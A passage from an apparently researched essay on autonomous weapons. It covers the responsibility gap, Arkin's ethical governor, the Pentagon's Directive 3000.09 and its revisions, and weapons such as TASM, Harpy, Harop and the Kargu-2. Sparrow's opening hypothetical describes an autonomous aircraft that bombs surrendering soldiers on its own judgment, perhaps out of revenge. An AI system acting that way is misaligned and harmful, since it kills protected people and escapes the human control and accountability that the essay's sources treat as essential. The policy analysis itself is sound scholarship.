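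In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it judges that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or because it wants revenge for the "deaths" of other robots. He asked who should stand trial. If the programmers warned everyone that the machine would learn and act in ways they could not foresee, blaming them seems as unfair as blaming parents for what a grown child does. The commander sent the machine out but did not choose this target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death, which is the least respect we owe an enemy, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical. Philosophers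 call this problem the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

The argument assumes a machine with goals of its own. Sparrow mentions the X-45 as a sign of what was coming, but concedes that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied differently in 2016. Engineers build bridges to an agreed tolerance for failure, they argued, and regulators could set one for robots. If a robot killed more civilians than the tolerance allowed, the people who set the standard or failed to meet it would be to blame. Deaths within the tolerance would be accidents, which war already involves. Sparrow had allowed for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically makes it impossible to find anyone responsible.

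Sparrow also doubted that human approval would last. The manager of Future Combat Systems, an Army programme to build a family of crewed and robot vehicles, had insisted that a person would approve any decision to use lethal force. Sparrow pointed out that the military reasons for building such machines, above all the speed of modern battle, are also reasons to let them fire without approval. Patriot crews had already let their system do so in 1991. The Pentagon cancelled the Army programme in 2009, mainly over its cost and design, before the prediction could be tested on its vehicles.

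Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had Army funding to explore whether a robot could behave better than a soldier. Robots do not panic or seek revenge, and they need not shoot first to save themselves. Arkin cited a 2006 Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. In a 2007 report and a 2009 book, Arkin described an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon.

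The governor first compares the proposed attack with prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the attack if it breaks any of them. It then checks for an order that requires the attack, and the robot holds its fire if there is none. Finally, it estimates the harm to civilians for each available weapon and firing position. It chooses the least harmful combination that would still work, or calls off the attack if the harm is too great for the military gain. In one computer simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and did not fire because the rules protected the site.

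The governor's weak point is the information it needs. In the simulation, the programmers told it who the fighters were and where the cemetery lay, but a robot in a real war would have to find this out. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, argued that robots could not tell combatants from civilians or judge whether a military advantage outweighed civilian deaths. Arkin accepted that the technology was not ready and later supported a moratorium until robots could do better than soldiers. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay on the website of ICRAC, the campaign group Sharkey helped to found, concedes part of Arkin's point. If the law does not expect perfect judgement from people, a machine that judges as well as they do might be good enough in some circumstances.

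The Navy also paid for ethical advice, but only after ordering the aircraft. In December 2008, 16 months after the X-47B contract, Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University delivered a report to the Office of Naval Research. They thought it too ambitious to give a robot a complete morality. They proposed a warrior's code instead, consisting of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which the robot would acquire through a mixture of fixed rules and learning. They also warned that the military would discover some deadly faults only by using the robots, which they called the "first-generation problem". One of their examples was an automated anti-aircraft gun in South Africa that malfunctioned in 2007 and killed nine soldiers. They urged thorough testing and warned against rushing to deploy.

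Sharkey's objection applies to this plan as well, since a robot cannot follow a warrior's code without recognising the people the code protects. The learning also makes the robot less predictable, which is the source of Sparrow's problem. But the warning about first-generation robots has held up well. It fits the Patriot deaths of 2003, though Patriot was not a learning machine, and any later system that works on the test range and fails among real people. The advice did not bind the Navy, and there is no sign that it changed the X-47B, which was unarmed.

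In September 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow, with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They wanted governments to discuss treaty limits on military robots, including a ban on machines that decide to kill. Lucy Suchman, who had helped write CPSR's assessment in the 1980s, later joined them. They worried that robots would have trouble telling civilians from soldiers and would make it easier to go to war. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) estimated that the number of ground robots in Middle Eastern conflict zones had grown from 150 in 2004 to between 6,000 and 12,000. Most were clearing bombs or looking into caves and buildings.

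On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which brought these arguments to a much wider audience. They predicted that weapons able to choose and attack targets without human intervention could arrive within 20 to 30 years. Such weapons, they argued, could not reliably distinguish civilians, weigh civilian harm against military gain, or feel the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting, and nobody could fairly be held responsible for the weapons' crimes. Governments, they said, should therefore ban them by treaty before anyone built them. The X-47B, which they discussed as a forerunner, had first flown 21 months earlier and would launch from a carrier six months later. The Pentagon issued its own policy on autonomy in weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, and UN talks began within about a year.

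Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, replied in 2013 that the campaigners had confused an unlawful weapon with an unlawful use of one. A machine that cannot recognise civilians might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert or submarines at sea, and a commander who sent it into a city would be committing the crime. Two other law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, thought a ban unworkable because autonomy arrives in small steps, each with a sensible purpose, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. They proposed that governments develop shared standards as the technology advanced. The X-45A and X-47B fit this account, since each aircraft took over more of the flying and none of the tests raised the question of who picks the target.

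Schmitt answers the claim that every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, but he doesn't show that armies would use such weapons only in empty deserts. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, had been used in crowded skies. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* accepts that a machine can reliably identify some targets, such as incoming missiles with a distinctive signature, but rejects the claim that it can reliably identify people. This distinction between kinds of target is easier to write into a rule than one between degrees of autonomy.

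### From strike aircraft to tanker

The Navy planned to follow the X-47B, a demonstrator, with an operational drone under a project called Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS). Officials argued for years over how much strike capability it should have. The Navy leaned towards a long-endurance surveillance drone with a few bombs, for use in places where nobody would shoot at it. John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted a stealthy aircraft that could attack well-defended targets, and in March 2015 he wrote to the defence secretary to complain that the Navy was asking for too little.

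The Pentagon's budget of February 2016 dropped both versions. Holland Michel and Gettinger report that the Navy recast the project as the MQ-25A Stingray, a refuelling drone that they still expected to have some ability to strike. The Navy's reasons were practical. Its carriers had no dedicated tanker, so F/A-18 fighters were using roughly a fifth to a third of their flights to refuel other fighters, which wore them out and left fewer for combat. The fighters also needed more range, because Chinese missiles threatened to keep the carriers far from any target. A tanker was simpler and cheaper than a stealthy bomber and would get a drone onto the carriers sooner. Boeing won the contract in 2018, and one of its test aircraft refuelled a fighter in June 2021.

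The public dispute over UCLASS was about range, stealth and money, and McCain, one of the sharpest critics, wanted a more dangerous aircraft. Ethical objections could still have played a part, since campaigners had been calling for a ban for more than three years when the Navy changed course. But their main objection did not apply to UCLASS. The Navy intended people to approve the aircraft's strikes, as they had with the X-45A, so the ban Human Rights Watch proposed would have allowed a strike version.

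Other military robots of the period failed for equally ordinary reasons. Holland Michel and Gettinger followed up 30 systems from Singer's book and found that 14 were cancelled or inactive by 2016. The Marines gave up a four-legged supply robot because it was too noisy, and the Coast Guard suspended a drone after a crash raised doubts about the technology.

Ethical concerns may also have had an influence that left few documents, since officials who expect a public outcry may never propose a drone that picks its own targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted pressure from campaigners among the obstacles to autonomy. However, the United States went on developing autonomous weapons while international opinion was turning against them. In the doctoral thesis *Fighting in the Future Tense*, Sherman (2022) attributes this to norms within American defence institutions that clash with the ones diplomats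 and campaigners promote.

The Pentagon kept pursuing armed drones that fly themselves. In 2025 the Air Force began flying two prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, designed to carry air-to-air missiles alongside crewed fighters. Officials say a person will decide when the aircraft fire, as Boeing's operators did with the X-45A in 2004.

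## The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons

Officials promise that a person will decide when the Air Force's new drones fire, but Pentagon policy doesn't require this. Under Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomy in weapons since 2012, the Air Force could build a version that chose its own targets, as long as it passed senior review.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who then worked in the Pentagon's policy office, led the working group that drafted the directive. The group started in about 2010, when the armed forces were buying remotely piloted aircraft in large numbers and planning what would come after them. A 2009 Air Force plan had left the legal and ethical issues for political and military leaders to resolve before any machine made lethal decisions. Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on 21 November 2012. It took about two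 years to write, so it can hardly have been a reply to *Losing Humanity*, despite the timing.

Scharre's group had a narrower aim than the campaigners. The US Department of Defense wanted to reduce "unintended engagements", attacks that harm people or things the operators did not mean to hit, and its policy does not mention ethics. The policy's list of possible causes includes human error, coding mistakes and jamming, and ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", the problem CPSR's members had raised in the 1980s.

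### Which weapons need senior review

The directive requires the armed services to test every weapon it covers in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and to check after each software change that the safety features still work. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must have a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns had exposed weaknesses in most of these areas.

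The route to approval then depends on how the military intends to use the weapon.

| Intended use | Route |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Ordinary approval |
| Human-supervised defence of crewed bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, without selecting people as targets | Ordinary approval |
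| Autonomous, but using only non-lethal means such as jamming, against equipment | Ordinary approval |
| Anything else | Senior review |

The second row describes Phalanx almost exactly, and it covers an Aegis ship defending itself or a Patriot battery guarding an air base. Senior review also takes place before formal development and before fielding, and all three systems had passed both points decades earlier, so they did not need it.

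The exemption does not cover weapons that target people, so a gun that fired automatically at intruders climbing a base's fence would need senior review. Some uses of the older systems fit the exemption's wording less clearly, such as an Aegis cruiser shielding a carrier several miles away or a Patriot battery moving with an advancing army. But there is no sign that the Pentagon ever treated either use as requiring review.

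The directive also bars semi-autonomous drones that lose contact with their operators from attacking targets that no operator has selected. It did not cover the X-47B because that aircraft was unarmed. The Navy's planned successor, a strike aircraft, would have gone through the ordinary approval process because people were going to authorize its attacks.

The same hardware can take either route, depending on its intended use. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), some weapons can already operate with full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy restrict them. Commanders may not lift such a restriction in the field without senior review.

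The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is still hard to draw. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected a specific group. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for tanks one at a time, the directive doesn't make clear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose or making their own choices.

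### Two approvals and a waiver

In the 2012 version, three people had to approve a weapon that needed senior review: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer. The first review covered plans and designs, and the second covered results.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
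|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrated this |
| Duration of an attack | The weapon finishes in the time its commander intends, or else stops or asks for instructions | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design makes failures, and loss of control to an enemy, less likely or less harmful | Sufficient safeguards are in place |
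| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed how the weapon performs in those conditions |
| Operators | No separate item | Crews have training, understandable displays and clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The first check comes before formal development, when the department has not yet committed serious money and stopping a weapon is still cheap. This is about as close as a defence ministry has come to acting on Collingridge's advice. But formal development begins only once the basic technology has matured, so DARPA or a company can build and fly a prototype without any senior review. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable error rate. Simpson and Müller's answer to Sparrow depended on regulators setting a tolerance in advance, whereas the directive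 requires only testing to a "sufficient standard" given the harm a failure could do, and leaves the three officials to decide what is sufficient.

They can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive every requirement except the legal review "in cases of urgent military operational need". The 2012 text sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the department to tell Congress about it. Wars create urgent needs, so the waiver is most likely to matter when a crew has the least time to learn how a new weapon fails. In 1991 the Army dropped its own restriction on Patriot's automatic mode under that kind of pressure.

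### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's main standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 text does not use the phrase "in the loop". A rule that a person must approve every shot would have prohibited Phalanx's automatic setting.

The word "appropriate" allows the amount of human involvement to vary. Just Security reports that the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment the weapon operates in. The word "judgment" also shifts attention from the moment of firing to the decision to use the weapon. For example, a commander who sends a weapon to destroy any tank it finds in a stretch of desert that holds only enemy forces has used judgment about the place,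 the time and the kind of target, though nobody has looked at any particular tank. Supporters of meaningful human control reply that the standard is too vague to constrain anyone, because the department that builds the weapons also decides what is appropriate.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Yet the directive defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human input, and it sets out how officials can approve them. The statement also misdescribes existing practice, because a Phalanx on its automatic setting has a person on the loop, supervising it, rather than in the loop.

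### The 2023 revision

The original directive would lapse on 21 November 2022 unless the US Department of Defense renewed it. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch called it in effect the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, though a temporary one that officials could waive. Five months later Mark Gubrud, a physicist who belonged to ICRAC, read it as a policy of "full speed ahead". Both readings went too far, since the directive neither prohibited such weapons nor ordered anyone to build them, but Gubrud was right that it gave developers a route to approval. In May 2017 the department removed the expiry clause when it reissued the directive with changes it called administrative.

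The full revision came out on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, ran the office that rewrote the policy. He and Scharre had written the 2015 introduction to the subject, one of the standard explanations of American policy, and each has now been in charge of a version of that policy.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman |
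| Approval before fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Defensive uses exempt from senior review | Protection of crewed bases and platforms | Also protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Advice on which weapons need review | No standing body | A working group |
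| Artificial intelligence | No separate rules | Must follow the department's 2020 AI principles |

The new working group brings together officials responsible for policy, acquisition, research, AI, testing, military planning and law. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that it would advise the armed services on whether a weapon needed senior review and warn them of problems the review might raise. The limit on area tightened the policy, since a weapon that stays within its time limit but strays far may reach people its commander never considered.

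The new exemption loosened the rules. The 2012 argument for letting supervised defences skip senior review was that people's lives depended on a reaction within seconds. That argument doesn't apply to a drone boat, which has nobody aboard, so the case for exempting its defences rests on the boat's cost and military value. The drafters also replaced "human operator" with "operator" throughout the definitions, but the glossary defines an operator as a person, which limits the effect of the change.

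Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim of the revision was a "common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of what the directive required. The legal site Lawfare judged the revised directive clearer but not very different in substance. Human Rights Watch called it an inadequate response to the danger and wanted the United States to negotiate a treaty.

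Horowitz has defended the approach by arguing that the armed forces want weapons that work. In 2026 he told NOTUS that he was not very worried about another rewrite because he trusted the military to put reliability first. That preference is a good reason to expect the military to reject a weapon that fails its tests. It is less reassuring about weapons like Patriot, which worked well in most conditions but was dangerous in a few. Horowitz added that Congress could help by passing a law that keeps people central to decisions about force. Human Rights Watch would agree, though it would not accept a national law as a substitute for a treaty.

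### What is known of its use

As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, and since the 2023 revision the department has not said publicly whether that has changed. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any lethal autonomous weapon was under formal assessment. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no reports that the United States had authorised an offensive autonomous weapon, and of no official statement that it had not. Congress may know more, because a December 2024 law requires the department to send the defence committees periodic reports on lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed.

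The empty record up to 2019 has several possible explanations. Programme managers may have chosen designs that left target selection to a person to avoid two extra rounds of approval from three busy Pentagon officials. In that case the review worked as a deterrent without being used. The Dutch weapons commission's early warnings to applicants have a similar effect. But commanders may not have wanted autonomous weapons, or the technology may not have been ready. The semi-autonomous category is also broad enough to include weapons that critics would call autonomous. Without a case on record, nobody outside the department can tell whether the three officials would ever refuse approval.

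### Late for air defence, early for attack

The directive came 28 to 32 years after the air defence systems were fielded and changed little about them. By then, the crews, the training and the habit of relying on automatic modes had been in place for a generation. Exempting the systems was also practical, since admirals would not have agreed to send ships to sea without them.

The sum comes out differently for American offensive weapons developed after the directive. None is publicly known to have reached units with authority to select its own targets, so the review lag for the first one is already negative:

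2012 − 2026 = −14 years.

The rule therefore came early for these weapons, at least in the United States. Other countries had already developed them, including Israel, whose Harpy had been able to find and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s. An early American rule was possible partly because no programme for such a weapon had a large budget or established users to defend it. Scharre's group also worked inside the department and did not have to persuade it from outside. The rule was easy to accept because it banned nothing and exempted what the armed services already relied on.

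Early rules are easier to agree on when they require little, and the directive required an approval process whose standards the department could interpret for itself. It can also help with offensive weapons only if it is still in force when they are ready. The executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress, as an analyst quoted by Small Wars Journal noted.

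### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also sets terms for companies that sell AI to the government. The update has to be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and for AI that people can steer and control, so it could lean towards either speed or safeguards.

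Yearly reviews can help keep the policy current. The department left the 2012 text essentially unchanged for ten years, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date six months later. But frequent rewriting also gives each administration more chances to remove a safeguard that constrains it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the order. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked six questions, with answers due by 26 June. Some were about dangers such as friendly fire and harm to civilians, and others were about the politics of American bases abroad. Gallego suggested that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked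 whether the department had studied this, and whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Later that month Gallego told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied.

The rewrite came as the Pentagon was planning to buy far more autonomous weapons. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* reported that the administration wanted $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons, up from $225 million the year before. The review process, which had no known cases by 2019, could soon have many at once.

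The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December no updated directive had appeared in public. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's timetable for a new command for drones and robots without mentioning an updated directive. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. A December 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of changes to the directive, so members of Congress could learn of a new version before the public does.

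Congress was meanwhile considering whether to set the rules itself. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the bill would write into law the existing review process and the requirement of appropriate human judgment, which it would explain in more detail than the directive does. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The department would have to log failures and near misses, and the bill would prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

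Most of the text came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urged the Pentagon to make full use of the weapons, so it was not an attempt to hold them back. It assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as intended. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

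The House version told the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it gave less detail and left more to the department. It went further on mission planning. The directive covers weapons, and software that proposes targets or plans an operation is not a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House committee wanted the directive to cover mission planning too, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change".

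The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate then voted 50 to 46 to take up its own, short of the 60 votes needed. POGO (2026), which monitors government spending and conduct, expected in September that negotiators from the two chambers might work from the committee's draft instead. In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's web page of documents on the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, still listed only the House version. No final text was public, so it was not yet known whether the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons had been kept.

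## Loitering munitions and other weapons that search for targets

The US Navy had an offensive weapon that could find its own targets about 30 years before the Pentagon had a policy on such weapons. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) says the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) entered service in 1982, while the missile reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* gives March 1983. A ship or submarine fired it towards an enemy vessel far beyond the horizon. Before reaching the vessel's expected position, the missile began to weave across the sea, scanning for enemy radar signals. It then used its own radar to lock on to a ship and attacked.

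Scharre calls TASM the first operational weapon that was fully autonomous, meaning that nobody could intervene after launch. The label depends on how a crew would have used it. The Pentagon's later policy would have classed the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew fired at a particular cruiser that a helicopter had found, and as autonomous if they fired into waters where Soviet warships might be. CAPTOR, an American seabed mine of the 1980s and 1990s, may also qualify as fully autonomous. It lay moored until it detected a submarine, then released a torpedo with a range of 8,000 yards. Scharre and Horowitz think it had more in common with loitering munitions than with ordinary mines.

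### A missile that officers did not want to fire

TASM could fly much farther than its own ship's sensors could reach. A missile flying at three-quarters of the speed of sound needs about half an hour to reach a target 450 kilometres away. In that time a warship moving at 30 knots could travel 28 kilometres in any direction, so it might be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute says TASM's career was short because the fleet of the time could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away.

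The missile's ability to search was supposed to make up for the uncertainty. But TASM could not reliably tell a warship from a freighter, and the wider it searched, the more likely it was to find a freighter. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre that captains might have accepted this risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy but would have been unlikely to get permission to fire in anything less. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire." Waste was also a concern, because a ship carried few of these missiles and would lose any that found no target.

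The Navy retired TASM in 1994 without ever firing it in combat. The missile was out of service for the last 18 years of its 30-year review lag.

### LOCAAS and the data link

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a more ambitious American attempt. According to an industry briefing on the Federation of American Scientists website, development began in 1990 as a joint Army and Air Force project. Aircraft would release these small missiles in large numbers, and each would search up to 50 square kilometres for tanks, air-defence vehicles or missile launchers. A laser scanned the ground, and software compared the shapes it found with a stored catalogue of targets.

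The Air Force had a good reason to want a swarm of cheap missiles overhead. In the 1991 Gulf War, its crews and their allies claimed to have destroyed about 100 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, roughly four times as many as Iraq probably owned. Researchers later could not confirm any of these kills. The launchers came out of hiding only long enough to fire, and missiles already in the air above them might have caught them.

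In a 2007 history of guided weapons for CSBA, a Washington think tank, the analyst Barry Watts reported that the project's hardest part, the recognition software, had gone surprisingly well. The expected price had risen from $33,000 a missile to about $75,000, still far less than a cruise missile. Watts nevertheless expected the Air Force to abandon the project, and it did. He attributed this mainly to senior officers' "cultural reluctance" to accept a strike weapon that chose its own targets. His best evidence was that the Air Force had insisted on adding a data link to keep a person in the loop, although the project was meant to show that the missile could operate on its own. Pilots were used to laser-guided bombs, which fall for less than 30 seconds and which a person can steer away from the target until just before impact.

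The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Boulanin and Verbruggen also name controversy over autonomous targeting, along with cost and technical trouble, as a key reason why the United States, Britain and Germany all abandoned loitering weapons of this kind. But for the US Air Force they cite the same CSBA study, and they call for more research into the debate. Watts only wondered whether the Army had dropped a similar missile for the same reason, and the Army complained about that missile's cost in its own budget papers.

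The original version of Britain's Brimstone missile could fly into an area chosen by the pilot and use its radar to find armoured vehicles. The Royal Air Force could not use it in Afghanistan, because British rules of engagement there required a person to control each strike. In 2008 the air force received a version with an added laser seeker, which let the crew mark the target. The missile kept its older mode, but the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2019 that Britain had rarely allowed that mode to be used in full.

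Officers' distrust therefore partly served as a norm years before any official policy on autonomy. But it was narrow, since McGrath's objections would not have applied if the missile had been cheap and able to recognise a freighter. The Air Force's demand for a data link comes closer to a real standard, because the Air Force kept it even after the software performed well. Even so, the same armed forces were willing to leave Phalanx on automatic. Rear Admiral David Hahn, who ran the Navy's research office in 2019, told the Center for Public Integrity that newer AI weapons were "just a different form" of the same thing. Officers who have worked beside a machine for 30 years tend to trust it, so this distrust is likely to fade.

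By 2014 public opinion was influencing at least how companies described their weapons. Lockheed Martin's website used the word "autonomous" three times to describe its new Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. After the New York Times wrote about the missile that November, the company changed the word to "semiautonomous" in several places and explained that the missile looks for a target people have already chosen. Scharre thinks the new description was the accurate one.

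### Harpy and the quarrel over China

Israel finished and sold the kind of weapon that the others had abandoned. In the 1982 Lebanon war, its air force had beaten Syrian air defences by using decoy drones together with missiles that home in on radar signals. Israel Aerospace Industries combined the drone and the missile in the Harpy, a loitering munition that was in service by the early 1990s.

Before launch, the crew programs the Harpy with a route, an area and the kinds of radar to attack. The Harpy flies to the area and switches on a receiver that picks up radar emissions. If it detects several radars, it follows preset priorities, and if it cannot find the preferred type, it moves on to the next. Then it dives into the antenna and explodes. If the enemy switches the radar off before the Harpy hits, it can break off its dive and go back to circling.

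Scharre and Horowitz compare it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars:

HARM: 90 km ÷ 1,200 km/h ≈ 4.5 minutes in the air

Harpy: 500 km ÷ 185 km/h ≈ 2.7 hours in the air

A pilot has to know about a particular radar before firing a HARM, or the missile will run out of fuel before finding anything. A Harpy's crew only needs to suspect that there are radars in the area. The two weapons' seekers may be equally simple, but the Harpy is autonomous because it has more time to search. The newer Harpy NG can stay in the air for nine hours.

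The Harpy's target also explains why buyers trusted it more than American officers trusted TASM. An air-defence radar emits a signal that few civilian objects imitate. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* adds that the weapon cannot learn or change its rules, which makes it more predictable than its reputation suggests. It still cannot identify who is standing next to the radar, or detect whether the enemy has put the radar on a hospital roof.

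Turkey, South Korea, India, Chile and China all bought the Harpy. China's Harpys led to a serious dispute between Israel and the United States, though not about autonomy. China had bought them in the 1990s and sent some back to Israel for work in 2004. The Bush administration feared that China would use them against Taiwan's radars and any American forces that came to help, and pressed Israel not to return them. Israel said that it was only replacing parts. Washington suspended cooperation on several projects, including the fighter that became the F-35, until the two governments reached an understanding on arms exports in August 2005. Israel then tightened its export controls.

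American officials cared about who owned the Harpys, not whether a machine should choose which radar to attack, so a remotely piloted weapon of the same range would have caused the same dispute. Even the export review came about ten years after the sale, and China is reported to have copied the weapon by then or soon afterwards.

### Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh

The Harop, a later weapon based on the Harpy, carries a camera and a data link. An operator watches the video, approves a target and can call off the dive until a few seconds before impact. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted only four operational loitering weapons in 2017 that could also attack without an operator, including the Harop. All four were Israeli, and their makers seem to have reserved the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences.

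Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region in the South Caucasus, in April 2016. It reportedly kept an operator in control throughout. The six targets included artillery, air-defence systems, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. In the much larger war of autumn 2020, Azerbaijan used loitering munitions more widely, along with Turkish armed drones.

The Harop gave a human operator control over each strike but removed the Harpy's restriction to radar targets. A Harpy could not have attacked the bus, because a bus emits no radar signal, whereas a Harop operator can attack anything the camera shows. A rule that only required a person to approve each strike would therefore have allowed the attack, while a rule that limited the weapon to radars would have prevented it.

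### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The common belief that an autonomous weapon first hunted human beings in Libya in 2020 rests on a few lines in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo. The panel described how forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish help, drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone, made by the Turkish company STM, that explodes when it hits its target.

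The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". New Scientist reported on the passage in May 2021, and newspapers around the world soon reported that a killer robot had been used in war.

The wording supports less than that. The "or" leaves open whether ordinary armed drones or Kargu-2s made the attacks, and "remotely engaged" suggests an operator. "Programmed to attack" describes what a weapon could do. The panel did not describe any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. A drone that no longer needs its data link may also be following a target that someone marked before the link was lost, although the word "find" suggests it could do more.

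STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied the story in an interview with Nikkei Asia, saying the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. But STM had earlier promoted the Kargu's machine learning and autonomous modes. The company had good reason to boast about these features before the story and play them down after it, so neither claim settles what happened.

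The panel established that the weapon was in Libya in breach of the embargo, but it remains unproved whether any of these drones selected and attacked a person without an operator's decision. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a processor, but not what the operator did. Only the people who launched it would have a record of that. A legal weapons review would not have helped outsiders either, since Turkey is not a party to the protocol that requires one and few states publish their reviews.

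### Jamming in Ukraine

One of McGrath's reasons for distrust was the cost of a wasted missile. That matters little in Ukraine, where small attack drones cost a few hundred dollars. The risk of hitting the wrong target remains, and McGrath's remedy, a data link that would let an officer communicate with the missile in flight, is harder to apply because the enemy jams the link.

A typical drone sends video by radio to a pilot, who steers it into the target. The link is weakest in the last few hundred metres. As the drone drops towards the ground, hills, trees and buildings block the signal, and jammers mounted on vehicles or carried by troops are closest. A drone that loses its pilot at that point usually misses. Designers have two main ways to prevent this. One is to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. The cable can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control to the end, but it adds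 weight and limits range. The other is to let a small onboard computer fly the last stretch.

Reports about "AI drones" in Ukraine often fail to separate two things that such a computer might do.

| | Lock-on guidance | Independent target selection |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | The pilot searches by video | Software searches the camera's images for types of object it has learned |
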